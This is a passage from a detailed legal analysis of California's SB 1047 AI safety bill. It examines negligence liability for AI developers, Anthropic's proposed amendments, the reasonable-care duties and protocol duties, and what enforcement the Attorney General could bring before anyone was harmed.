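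Guns are the usual comparison. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes protected manufacturers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or too hard for courts to administer. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against the maker of pistols used to kill eight people in a San Francisco office tower. The court relied on a statute that protected gun makers, but legislators repealed it the following year and added the sentence to section 1714 that denies the gun industry an exemption from ordinary care. Congress gave the industry new federal protection in 2005. AI developers had neither kind of protection, so they could not assume that they would be treated like gun makers.

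Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The bill's critical harms were large by definition. Wiener's claim that the liability already existed was therefore weakest for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and much stronger for harm to a single victim of a careless release.

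Which state's law applies depends partly on where the injury happens, so an attack that spread across the country could lead to suits under many different rules. The RAND report said states might split over AI misuse as they have over guns. It predicted "considerable uncertainty" and a series of expensive legal battles for a careless developer, many of which would end in settlements. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it plausible that many courts would let such cases go ahead, leaving a jury to decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, but expected that others might not. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both publications, so they are not independent.

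Some people in the industry held that developers should owe nothing for misuse. In June 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to particular applications of a technology, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls this view of the law indefensible, though he conceded in 2026 that the right amount of liability for misuse was still unclear. In 2024 his position was stronger than Ng's. Section 1714 set the default, no statute exempted developers, and the general trend was to hold people responsible for crimes that they carelessly and foreseeably enabled. A California developer that released a model without reasonable safeguards could expect a serious claim if a criminal used it to kill people, though it would not necessarily lose. Plaintiffs have since begun to test the question. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes,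 for example, the wrongful death claims that families are bringing against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University.

### If the law was enough, why legislate?

Wiener told developers that they were already liable under a law far broader than his bill, but he also argued that California needed the bill. In February, Semafor had asked him why the state should regulate companies that were already limiting their models for fear of lawsuits. He answered that some labs took safety less seriously than others and that the state could not simply trust them, so there had to be a standard. His July letter added that the large companies had promised the White House to test their models, but that such promises could change with new leadership or stronger competition.

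Van der Merwe and colleagues give better reasons why a duty can exist and still do too little. Besides the limit that a company's resources place on damages, lawsuits take years and most of them settle, so courts get few chances to say what reasonable care requires. The companies most confident in their models are also the most likely to release them, whether or not the confidence is justified, and they worry least about being sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. On this view Wiener's two claims are compatible, but he could not also tell investors that the bill added almost nothing, because it could change what careless companies did only by putting some new pressure on them.

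Andreessen Horowitz called the bill unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons, or to carry out large cyberattacks, but it also said that tort law reached developers only to a limited extent. These statements are consistent if only the person who commits the crime should answer for it, and the firm did say that the law should penalize "bad conduct" instead of singling out a technology. But a criminal statute that punishes the attacker gives a developer no reason to pay for a $20 million test. If tort law gave it little reason either, then hardly any law discouraged the careless release of a dangerous model, which was the gap Wiener said he wanted to close.

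The firm has since held much the same position. *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from a16z, accepts that traditional tort law applies to anyone who uses AI negligently, but objects to lawsuits that could impose "massive punishments" on the makers of general-purpose tools for what their users do.

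## August 2024: reasonable care is written into the bill

Anthropic addressed whether a developer should be liable when a criminal uses its model, a question that Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz had mostly avoided. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider SB 1047. Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes listed in the letter.

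### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic mainly objected that the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety and security protocol before any harm had occurred. It thought this might suit a mature industry, but the best way to make AI models safe was still a research question. Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing each new model and tightening safeguards as the danger grew. The company still found many ambiguities in the policy during the first product launch under it. Anthropic feared that state agencies writing standards for everyone would get some of them wrong.

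Under its alternative, anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a protocol and follow it, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a disaster, the Attorney General could act only against a developer that had no protocol, ignored or lied about the one it had, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a developer would share the liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had also contributed.

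Anthropic defended this shared liability by comparing AI models with laptops. Courts would rightly decline to blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the company has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers owe a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, and that the bill was mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

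An injured person could already have made the laptop argument in court, since the *Rowland* factors include the burden of prevention and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. But courts had not settled how far the duty reached when a criminal misused a model, so a statute that adopted the argument would have strengthened the law, not just clarified it, by deciding an open question against developers. Anthropic also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, which would be surprising if the existing duty were already effective.

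### What the amendments changed

The committee approved an amended bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, wrote that the committee's changes replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. He explained that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law.

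Wiener acknowledged that the amendments did not reflect "100%" of what Anthropic had requested, as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted, as one of four factors |
| Limit enforcement before harm to dishonesty, a missing or ignored protocol, or imminent danger | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation |
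| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though another state agency took over its guidance and audit rules |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours |
| Remove the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | Kept |
| Remove identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Kept |

The passed text also brought the first outside audit forward to 2026, from 2028 in the June version.

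Commentators disagreed about how much the new standard changed. Brookings thought that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers, but that reasonable care would likely bring more legal certainty because it had centuries of precedent behind it. Werbach, in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, considered the two standards the same in practice and thought the change guarded against judges who might have read the old one too strictly. Brookings had the better argument, at least for a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, like the $40 million test in the earlier example.

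On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. It believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. One benefit it listed was that the bill clarified existing tort law "to ensure" that developers of foundational models might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Before the bill, nobody could be sure that they might, so Anthropic was again describing a change as a clarification.

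Two of its remaining worries concerned reasonable care. An auditor would have to assess a company's compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, which a jury normally judges after an injury. And the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before anyone was hurt. Brookings overlooked this power when it wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

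### The duties in section 22603

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's final text contained most of a developer's duties, several of which required only reasonable care. Before training a covered model, the developer had to set up reasonable cybersecurity, appropriate to the risks and to attackers with significant skill and resources. The developer's protocol had to include a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

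Most of this would be familiar to a negligence lawyer. The drafters wrote as if the duty already existed, requiring the protocol to describe protections that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model. The tracing rule is different, because negligence law does not ordinarily require potential defendants to make themselves easier for victims to identify. A duty phrased as reasonable care could therefore still require something new.

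Other duties were fixed, and a developer could not excuse a breach by showing that it had behaved sensibly. It had to:

- be able to shut down the model and all copies under its control;
- write a protocol, publish it with limited redactions, follow it as written and review it every year;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report;
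- send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance;
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of the model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, or behavior no user had requested. Negligence law may require a company to warn people it has endangered, but it sets no deadline for telling the state.

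The cost of these fixed duties was probably modest. Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, singled out the audit in his line-by-line *Guide to SB 1047* as the first requirement that might impose a real cost a developer would otherwise avoid. He cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. At $500,000 each, three yearly audits of the $200 million model in the invented case would cost $1.5 million, or 0.75% of the computing cost. The market is weak evidence, since Mowshowitz admitted that few people had traded in it, but even an audit costing several times as much would be cheap next to the $20 million misuse test.

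The duty to follow the protocol as written departs from negligence law. Suppose two developers skip a misuse test that would cost $40 million and prevent $25 million of expected harm, but only the first had promised the test in its protocol. In a negligence case, both could argue that the test wasn't worth its cost, although a jury might hold the broken promise against the first company. Under SB 1047, the first company would have violated the law even if the test wasn't worth its cost, unless it had properly amended its protocol beforehand. The second would have complied if the rest of its plan amounted to reasonable care. Developers therefore had some reason to promise less, and only the general duty of care and the comparison with rivals' protocols discouraged this.

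Subdivision (c) differed from the rest of the section. It prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it did not mention care.

| Duty in section 22603 | Standard in the bill | Ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model, test it and install safeguards | Reasonable care | The same standard, but nobody can claim before an injury |
| Make the model's actions traceable | Reasonable care | No general duty |
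| Be able to shut the model down | Fixed | Evidence of reasonable care |
| Publish a protocol and follow it as written | Fixed | No duty to publish; breaking one's own rules is evidence of carelessness |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Fixed | Evidence of reasonable care |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Fixed | No duty to report to the state |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk (subdivision (c)) | No mention of care | The issue is whether releasing the model was careless |

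The bill was also narrower than negligence law. A developer whose carelessness led to one death could owe damages under section 1714 of the Civil Code, but section 22603 required care only against critical harm.

### Could a careful developer break the release ban?

Suppose the developer in the invented case runs the $20 million test, fixes the problems it finds and concludes that the chance of a $1 billion attack has fallen from 3% to 0.5%. It could add another safeguard for $10 million. Based on what the developer knows, the safeguard would prevent at most $5 million of expected harm, so the developer releases the model without it. But the test missed a weakness that nobody in the field yet knew how to detect, and the real chance of an attack is still 3%. The safeguard would have prevented almost $30 million of expected harm.

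The developer would have a good defense in a negligence case, because it acted reasonably on the information available. Subdivision (c) forbade release if "there is an unreasonable risk", and judges would have had to decide whether that meant the risk a careful developer would have seen or the actual risk.

The wording gives the state a serious argument for the second meaning. The Legislature required "reasonable care" repeatedly in the same section but not in (c), and courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate. If (c) required only care, it would add little to the separate duty to take reasonable care over safeguards. The factors in section 22606(b) for judging a developer's care also apply only to "reasonable care as required in Section 22603", and (c) does not require any. California also has precedent for judging a product instead of the company's conduct. In *Barker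 v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a loader that injured its operator, the state Supreme Court allowed juries to use hindsight when deciding whether a product's design is too dangerous.

The developer can answer that "unreasonable risk" is itself the language of negligence. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated, defines it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Once an attack has happened, its chance looks like 100%, so a court that used hindsight without limit would find the risk unreasonable after every disaster. The natural alternative is to judge the probability as a reasonable developer would have on the day of release. Legislators had just replaced "reasonable assurance" partly because, in Calvin's account, nobody could foresee every harm, so it would be odd for them to have kept a stricter rule in an adjacent subdivision.

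Supporters generally took the more forgiving view. *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had signed a letter supporting the bill, describes a developer that tests its model thoroughly for the ability to make a biological weapon and then releases it openly. Years later, someone finds a new way of building tools around the model and uses it to make such a weapon. The post concludes that the developer would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have anticipated the breakthrough. The writer had checked the meaning of reasonable care with a law professor, but the conclusion depends on that standard, which (c) omits.

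The forgiving reading seems better for penalties and damages, which depend on what the developer has already done. The choice of reading matters less for a court order about future conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) described a court telling a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute its model commercially. By then, the state would have explained the danger in court, so even a developer that was blameless at release would know about it. Continuing to sell the model without doing anything about the danger would probably be negligent under ordinary law too.

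The harsher reading would have done the most harm to developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot withdraw them. But it was foreseeable that people would remove a published model's safeguards. Brookings noted that people could do this to the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that this mattered only to the extent that existing tort law did not already require the same care. Supporters assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheaply altered copies. Read literally, however, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake.

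### The four factors

The amendments set out what courts should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Section 22606(b) listed the quality of the developer's protocol; how faithfully the developer had followed it; whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models; and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm. These factors were all "relevant but not conclusive".

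Courts treat industry custom in much the same way. Like the tug owners in Hand's 1932 case, a developer whose protocol matched its rivals' could still have lost under SB 1047. One with a worse protocol could have won by showing that its model was less dangerous or that it had protected the public in other ways. Complying with the bill's paperwork requirements would not have been a defense either, because section 22608 preserved all duties under other laws.

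The Legislature could have chosen a rule that gave custom more weight. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established customs of their professions, and accept a minority school of practice even if most practitioners reject it. He thinks this standard is arguably a better fit for AI, because practices are changing quickly and companies differ so much that one standard of reasonableness would be hard to define. He adds that customary care still allows liability for obviously unacceptable practices, and requires experts to describe the industry's customs in court. Anthropic's July proposal was similar in part, since it expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented. But a customary standard would probably have excused the tug owners who did without radios.

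An essay in Noema describes current negligence law as almost that lenient already. It argues that a company that did all the standard fine-tuning, testing and evaluation would probably escape liability if a user got around its model's safeguards and ran a massive scam with it, probably even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The essay underrates how much that knowledge would hurt the company in front of a jury, but it is right that a plaintiff would have to point to a better precaution. The bill would have made that knowledge harder to discount, because it considered how rigorously a company had investigated and managed its risks separately from how the company compared with others.

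None of the four factors covers the cost of a precaution or the usefulness of the model. But the list was not exclusive, so a developer could still have argued that a test was not worth its cost. The factors are mostly about planning and investigation, and a developer that read only this list might have concluded that careful documentation would protect it.

### Clarification or regulation?

Brookings concluded that SB 1047 "largely clarifies" what reasonable care means for the largest models, instead of creating new and potentially burdensome standards. That description fits the duties to test a model and install safeguards, but not the yearly audit, the published protocol and the shutdown capability, which the article lists in its next sentence.

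Mowshowitz argued against the bill's opponents that if the law already required reasonable care, the bill could not threaten a company's plans, because they were either already unlawful or would remain lawful. This argument works only where the existing duty was clear. A company could reasonably have believed in August 2024 that a court would not hold it responsible for a stranger's crime, and section 22603 would have ended that uncertainty in dealings with the state. Mowshowitz called the measure a transparency bill at heart. He also relayed Ramakrishnan's point that tort law exists partly to deter carelessness, so writing a duty down can be useful even if the rule stays the same.

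The bill named the catastrophes a developer had to consider, and it required the developer to think about criminals, thieves and people who modify the model. It did not specify which tests were good enough or how large a risk was unreasonable. Choi warns that reasonableness works badly as a standard where experts are deeply divided, and that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have mostly failed. He is more hopeful about AI because a small group of developers use similar methods, but he notes that NIST's risk framework left thresholds to "human judgment". SB 1047 left much the same judgment to each company and required it to put its answer in writing.

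Choi wanted liability to focus on the people who build AI systems, and he called the bill a step in that direction. He added that courts could hear negligence claims against developers without waiting for legislation. But his account of ordinary negligence also gives a reason not to call the bill a restatement of it. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. Under SB 1047, a developer could violate its duty of care even if its model had harmed no one.

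Judges have argued for a century about whether a duty like that belongs to tort law. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales some distance away, injuring Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected her claim because the guards had not been careless toward her. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten others' safety unreasonably.

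The duty in SB 1047 resembles the one Andrews described. A developer had to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whether or not any potential victim could be identified. The existing duty of care also protected strangers, as van der Merwe and colleagues had pointed out. But even Andrews was writing about a woman who was suing for her own injury. SB 1047 gave the claim to the Attorney General, and the penalties would have gone to a state fund.

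People who liked the bill saw this too. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), founders of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, admired the February version for establishing a duty of care "for the first time", and thought the tech lobby had since "de-fanged" the bill. They were wrong if they meant that AI developers had previously owed no one any care. Werbach called reasonable care the "bedrock standard" of negligence but classed SB 1047 as regulation before harm occurs, needing liability afterward to complement it. A year after the veto, the staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee described the bill similarly, as a "regulatory framework" intended to prevent catastrophic harms.

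## What the Attorney General could do before anyone was hurt

Only the Attorney General could enforce SB 1047, so how far the bill departed from tort law depended heavily on what the state could do when a developer was careless but nobody was hurt. In the California Legislature's final text, section 22606(a) let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter" and listed seven kinds of relief. Most had no stated condition, but the most expensive one did.

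### Seven remedies

The last column assumes the invented case from the earlier sections, in which a developer with $200 million of training compute skips a $20 million misuse test and no attack happens.

| Remedy in section 22606(a) | Condition in the text | If no attack happens |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Penalty of up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for later violations | The violation causes death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or is an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" | Nothing, unless the danger is imminent |
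| (2) Labor Code penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules | A breach that also violates the Labor Code | Only if the developer silenced or punished an employee |
| (3) Penalties for cloud operators and auditors | A violation of their own duties | Does not apply to developers |
| (4) Injunction, or a declaration of what the law requires | None | Available |
| (5) Damages, including punitive damages | None stated | No loss to compensate |
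| (6) Attorney's fees and costs | None | Available |
| (7) Any other relief the court finds appropriate | None | Available at the judge's discretion |

For this developer, the caps in paragraph (1) were $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one, the same as under the early text. They depended on the market price of the computing power, not on the size of the harm, so the penalty for a first violation that led to an attack causing $1 billion in damage would have been at most 2% of the loss.

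After legislators added the harm condition in August, the penalty gave developers much less reason to run the test. Skipping the test carries a 3% chance of an attack, so the expected penalty is at most $600,000. The expected damages are $30 million, fifty times as much, though a developer could hope to avoid some of them.

The smaller penalties had no such condition. The state could have fined a cloud company for failing to ask a large customer for identification, even if nobody had been harmed, but it could not have fined a developer for releasing a dangerous model untested until the danger became imminent. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024, in Fortune) gave the bill's penalties as up to $50,000 for a first violation and a further $100,000 for later ones, but those figures applied to cloud operators and auditors. A first penalty for the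 developer in the invented case could have been 400 times as large as a first penalty for them.

Paragraph (5) stated no condition for damages, but damages compensate for a loss, so a court has nothing to award without one. Punitive damages are added to actual damages and require clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described the damages as redress for harms that violations had caused, though the bill did not specify who would receive the money. The paragraph might have mattered a good deal after a disaster, because a court could have decided that the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims, did not limit a claim under a statute. The state might then have recovered the $400 million of income that businesses lost in the hypothetical blackout and usually could not recover themselves.

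### How small an injury would have been enough?

Some readers of the bill asked whether the state could have sought a large penalty for an ordinary injury, far short of a catastrophe. Paragraph (1) did not use the term "critical harm", and it set no minimum for bodily harm, property harm or theft. Mowshowitz assumed in his short summary that the state could not have done so, and tied penalties to violations that caused or materially enabled critical harm.

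The catastrophe threshold mattered at an earlier step, because the state first had to prove a violation, and the developer's duties of care concerned only critical harm. Suppose the developer promised the misuse test in its protocol but never ran it, and the test would have exposed a weakness that lets people use the model to break into many kinds of computer system. Nobody attacks the power grid, but a thief uses the weakness to take $2,000 from someone's bank account. The developer has violated the bill, the violation arguably caused a theft, and the state could have sought up to $20 million. The victim's own negligence claim would be worth about $2,000, and the economic loss rule might defeat it. A judge would presumably have ordered much less than the maximum, but the bill contained no guidance on the amount.

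The developer could have argued that the thief caused the theft and that its own failure only enabled it. The bill defined critical harms as those that a model caused "or materially enabled", whereas paragraph (1) required that the violation cause the injury. Under tort law, that argument carries little weight when the crime was foreseeable, but judges would have had to decide whether legislators meant the difference in wording.

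The word "theft" might even have covered theft from the developer itself, since paragraph (1) did not specify whose property had to be taken. If hackers stole a model's weights because the developer had neglected the cybersecurity that the bill required, the state could have argued that the violation caused a theft of property, and sought a penalty before anyone outside the company had lost anything. The bill treated the theft of weights as a safety incident in itself, which gives this reading some support.

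Without an injury or a theft, the state had to show an imminent danger. A 3% chance of an attack at some unknown date is a serious risk, but hardly an imminent one. It would become imminent if, for example, the developer learned that a criminal group was already using the model to map the water system. California's nursing home rules are stricter. They allow large penalties for a violation that creates either an imminent danger or a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and the California Supreme Court held in *Kizer v. County of San Mateo* (1991) that the state need not prove actual harm to collect them. Penalties without an injury were therefore ordinary in California safety regulation, though not in negligence law.

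### Could the state sue at all before harm?

Section 22606(a) let the Attorney General sue over any violation, and the harm condition applied only to paragraph (1). The text therefore supports Anthropic (2024), which recognized that injunctions were still possible before any harm, over Brookings, which thought the state had to wait until critical harm was at least imminent.

Brookings described the rule for large penalties as if it governed every suit, and even for penalties it put the threshold too high. Kohler (2024) wrote more accurately in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Attorney General could seek damages and injunctions generally, and civil penalties in limited circumstances. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state had to wait for a catastrophe before suing but could ask a company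 to stop a dangerous operation. That was closer than Brookings's account, although a company would have had to comply only if a judge ordered it to.

It is harder to say how difficult an injunction would have been to get. The state can get one more easily when a statute specifically provides for injunctions, as section 22606(a)(4) did. Mowshowitz thought the bar was high, and Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, but that is the usual rule when one private party sues another.

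In the leading case, Imperial County had permitted IT Corporation to dispose of waste from geothermal plants and pesticide users at a hazardous waste site, but the county's planning director found that about 66% of the waste over two months came from other industries. Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that when legislators ban an activity and authorize injunctions against it, they have already decided that it harms the public. If the government will probably win at trial, courts therefore presume that the public would suffer more without an injunction than the defendant would with one. To rebut this presumption, the defendant must show that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm, and only then does the judge compare the actual harm to each side. IT Corporation stood to lose substantial revenue, but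 the court did not consider that grave enough because the company could still accept the permitted waste.

Later courts have applied the rule broadly. According to a case note by the law firm Severson, the presumption also applies when a government asks a court to order a defendant to act, although judges examine such orders more closely. An opinion published by the California Courts repeats a principle from a 2020 case against Uber that an order to stop breaking the law does a defendant no grave or irreparable harm. The opinion concerned landowners who had blocked part of a public right of way without permits.

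If the developer in the invented case had promised the misuse test in its protocol and then skipped it, the Attorney General would have needed only the protocol and proof that nobody ran the test. Because the duty to follow the protocol was fixed, the state would have been likely to win at trial, so the judge would have presumed harm to the public and the developer would have had to explain why a pause for testing was a grave injury. If the protocol had never mentioned the test, the state would have had to show that leaving it out was probably careless, with experts disagreeing about the probabilities. Calvin and Mowshowitz were therefore right mainly about the duties of reasonable care. The state would have faced a fairly low bar in enforcing the audit, the published protocol and the other fixed duties.

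The bill would also have made it easier for the Attorney General to get evidence. Under existing law, the office can subpoena a company's records, but somebody has to suspect a problem first. SB 1047 would have required developers to send the Attorney General annual statements of compliance and reports of safety incidents. The Attorney General could also have demanded the full protocol and the full audit report, including any violations the auditor had found. Anthropic was uneasy about the auditors' role, but its best guess was that it would not lead to unnecessary enforcement.

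The August amendments deleted the explicit mention of orders to shut down or delete a model. A judge could still have ordered either under paragraphs (4) and (7), but *IT Corp.* suggests the order would have been narrower, since the waste site in that case stayed open for the waste it was allowed to take.

### Injunctions against threatened torts

Under tort law, courts can also sometimes act before anyone is injured. Chalfant (2024), a Los Angeles judge, wrote in a tentative ruling that courts can generally grant an injunction to protect a legal right or to prevent someone from invading it. But the threat can be hard to prove. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a dispute between a congregation and its denomination, a California Court of Appeal held that the plaintiff needs evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant intends to do what the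 order would forbid, and that fear about the future is not enough.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to stop burying toxic chemicals beside a village, partly above an abandoned coal mine, and to dig up the waste already there. No accident had happened, but the court found that one was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the order but wanted a more flexible test, under which the more severe the threatened harm, the less probable it would have to be.

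Ryan's approach resembles Hand's formula and would suit rare catastrophes. Under the majority's approach, a person living near the power station in the invented case would almost certainly lose, because a 3% chance is far from highly probable. They would also have to persuade the judge that a developer owes them a duty to prevent a stranger's crime, which was still an open question. SB 1047 would have removed both obstacles for the Attorney General, who would have needed to prove only that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules.

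### Public nuisance

The state could also use the broader law of public nuisance. Sections 3479 and 3480 of the Civil Code define a public nuisance as something that is harmful to health or obstructs the use or enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, as the California Supreme Court explained in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), when it upheld an order against gang activity in a San Jose neighborhood. The conduct does not have to be a crime. Local prosecutors can bring these cases under a specific statute, and the Attorney General can do so under the office's general powers. The usual remedy is an order to end the nuisance. The general nuisance statutes provide no civil penalty per violation.

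For some nuisances, breaking a particular rule is enough, without proof of injury. In 1977 the district attorney of Tulare County sued the Synanon Foundation, which was operating a private airport without a permit. As Franson (1979) recounted in *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc.*, the trial court refused an emergency order because the district attorney had not shown that any injury would occur before a hearing, but it later barred the foundation from using the airport until trial. No comparable rule existed for AI models in 2024, so the Attorney General would have had to prove an actual interference with the public.

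In the most useful precedent, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. A Court of Appeal upheld the companies' liability because they had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. The trial court had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion to remove the hazard from homes, much of it before another child was poisoned. The Court of Appeal limited the order to older houses, and the companies settled for $305 million. A developer that promoted a model for a use it knew to be dangerous might face a similar claim, and removing the danger could cost far more than $20 million.

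Most unsafe models would be harder to sue over than lead paint, which was already on the walls, because an untested model might never hurt anyone. In 2005 a Court of Appeal rejected public nuisance and unfair competition claims against gun makers because the local governments suing them had no evidence that the companies' sales practices had put guns into criminals' hands. A prosecutor who sued over a skipped test before any attack would have the same problem. The case would be much stronger if the model was already helping people build weapons.

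### The Unfair Competition Law

The Attorney General's most flexible existing power came from the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2004 a private person has had to lose money or property before suing under it, but the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone did. A court can issue an injunction against a company that proposes to do something the law forbids, and it can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

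Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. In 2022 a Court of Appeal upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related advertising statute, for marketing pelvic mesh implants without adequate warnings. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The law also covers statements outside conventional advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a claim proceed over letters and press releases in which Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

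A developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model for misuse could therefore have been sued in 2024, before any attack and without SB 1047. Anthropic overlooked this when it told Newsom that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans. But a developer that had said nothing about safety could not have been sued for lying about it. SB 1047 would have closed that gap by requiring every covered developer to publish a safety protocol.

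The ban on unfair practices is less certain to apply. In consumer cases, some courts weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice. That would count against the developer in the invented case, since testing the model would have prevented more expected harm than it cost. Other courts require the practice to offend a specific policy that legislators have adopted, and in 2024 California had no such policy on testing AI models.

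The Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices covers violations of other laws. In 2020 the Attorney General and three city attorneys used it with a labor statute to win an order that Uber and Lyft stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors. Negligence is a poor basis for such a claim, because federal courts applying the Unfair Competition Law have generally held that breaking a common-law duty is not enough. SB 1047 would have provided a much stronger basis, because every duty in section 22603 would have been statutory.

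That could have undone part of the August compromise. Legislators had limited the large penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, but the bill expressly left other laws in place, and the Unfair Competition Law's penalties are normally added to those under other statutes. At $2,500 each, 8,000 violations would total $20 million. If a court had counted one violation for each customer who used an untested model, a successful developer could easily have exceeded the cap in paragraph (1) even if nobody was injured. A developer would have answered that the specific limit should prevail over the general law, and that skipping one test is one violation. Judges have considerable discretion over how to count violations.

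In January 2025, after the veto, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office issued two advisories listing California laws that already applied to AI. McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) treats them as a sign that Bonta is willing to "push the limits" of those laws.

### Did the August change remove the protection that mattered?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a supporter of the bill who wanted early enforcement, complained in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the amended version was basically usable only after something very bad had happened. He expected companies to "roll the dice" and let lawyers deal with the consequences.

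Marcus was wrong about the injunctions but had a point that developers might gamble on not being caught. Suppose a developer skipped a $20 million test, and the state had a one-in-four chance of discovering this and winning an order to run it. The developer's expected cost would be $5 million, plus legal fees and any lost sales. It would owe no large penalty for the months in which the public had faced the extra risk. On these numbers, waiting for the state to sue is cheaper than testing.

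The earlier text would have given developers a stronger incentive to test, though not as strong as Marcus implied. With the same one-in-four chance and the maximum first penalty, the expected penalty for skipping the test rises to $10 million, half the price of the test. Damages after an attack were potentially the larger incentive under both versions, because skipping the test adds $25 million to the expected harm. Gaps in negligence law, however, reduce how much of that a developer would expect to pay. Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, SB 53, went back to penalties that did not depend on an injury.

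Removing the Frontier Model Division may have weakened early enforcement more than any other change, because a lower chance of discovery reduces the threat of both injunctions and penalties. It left the Attorney General relying on audits, developers' own reports and employees willing to talk. Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and he singled out its whistleblower protections as critical.

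## How the bill would have changed the risk of being sued, and the veto

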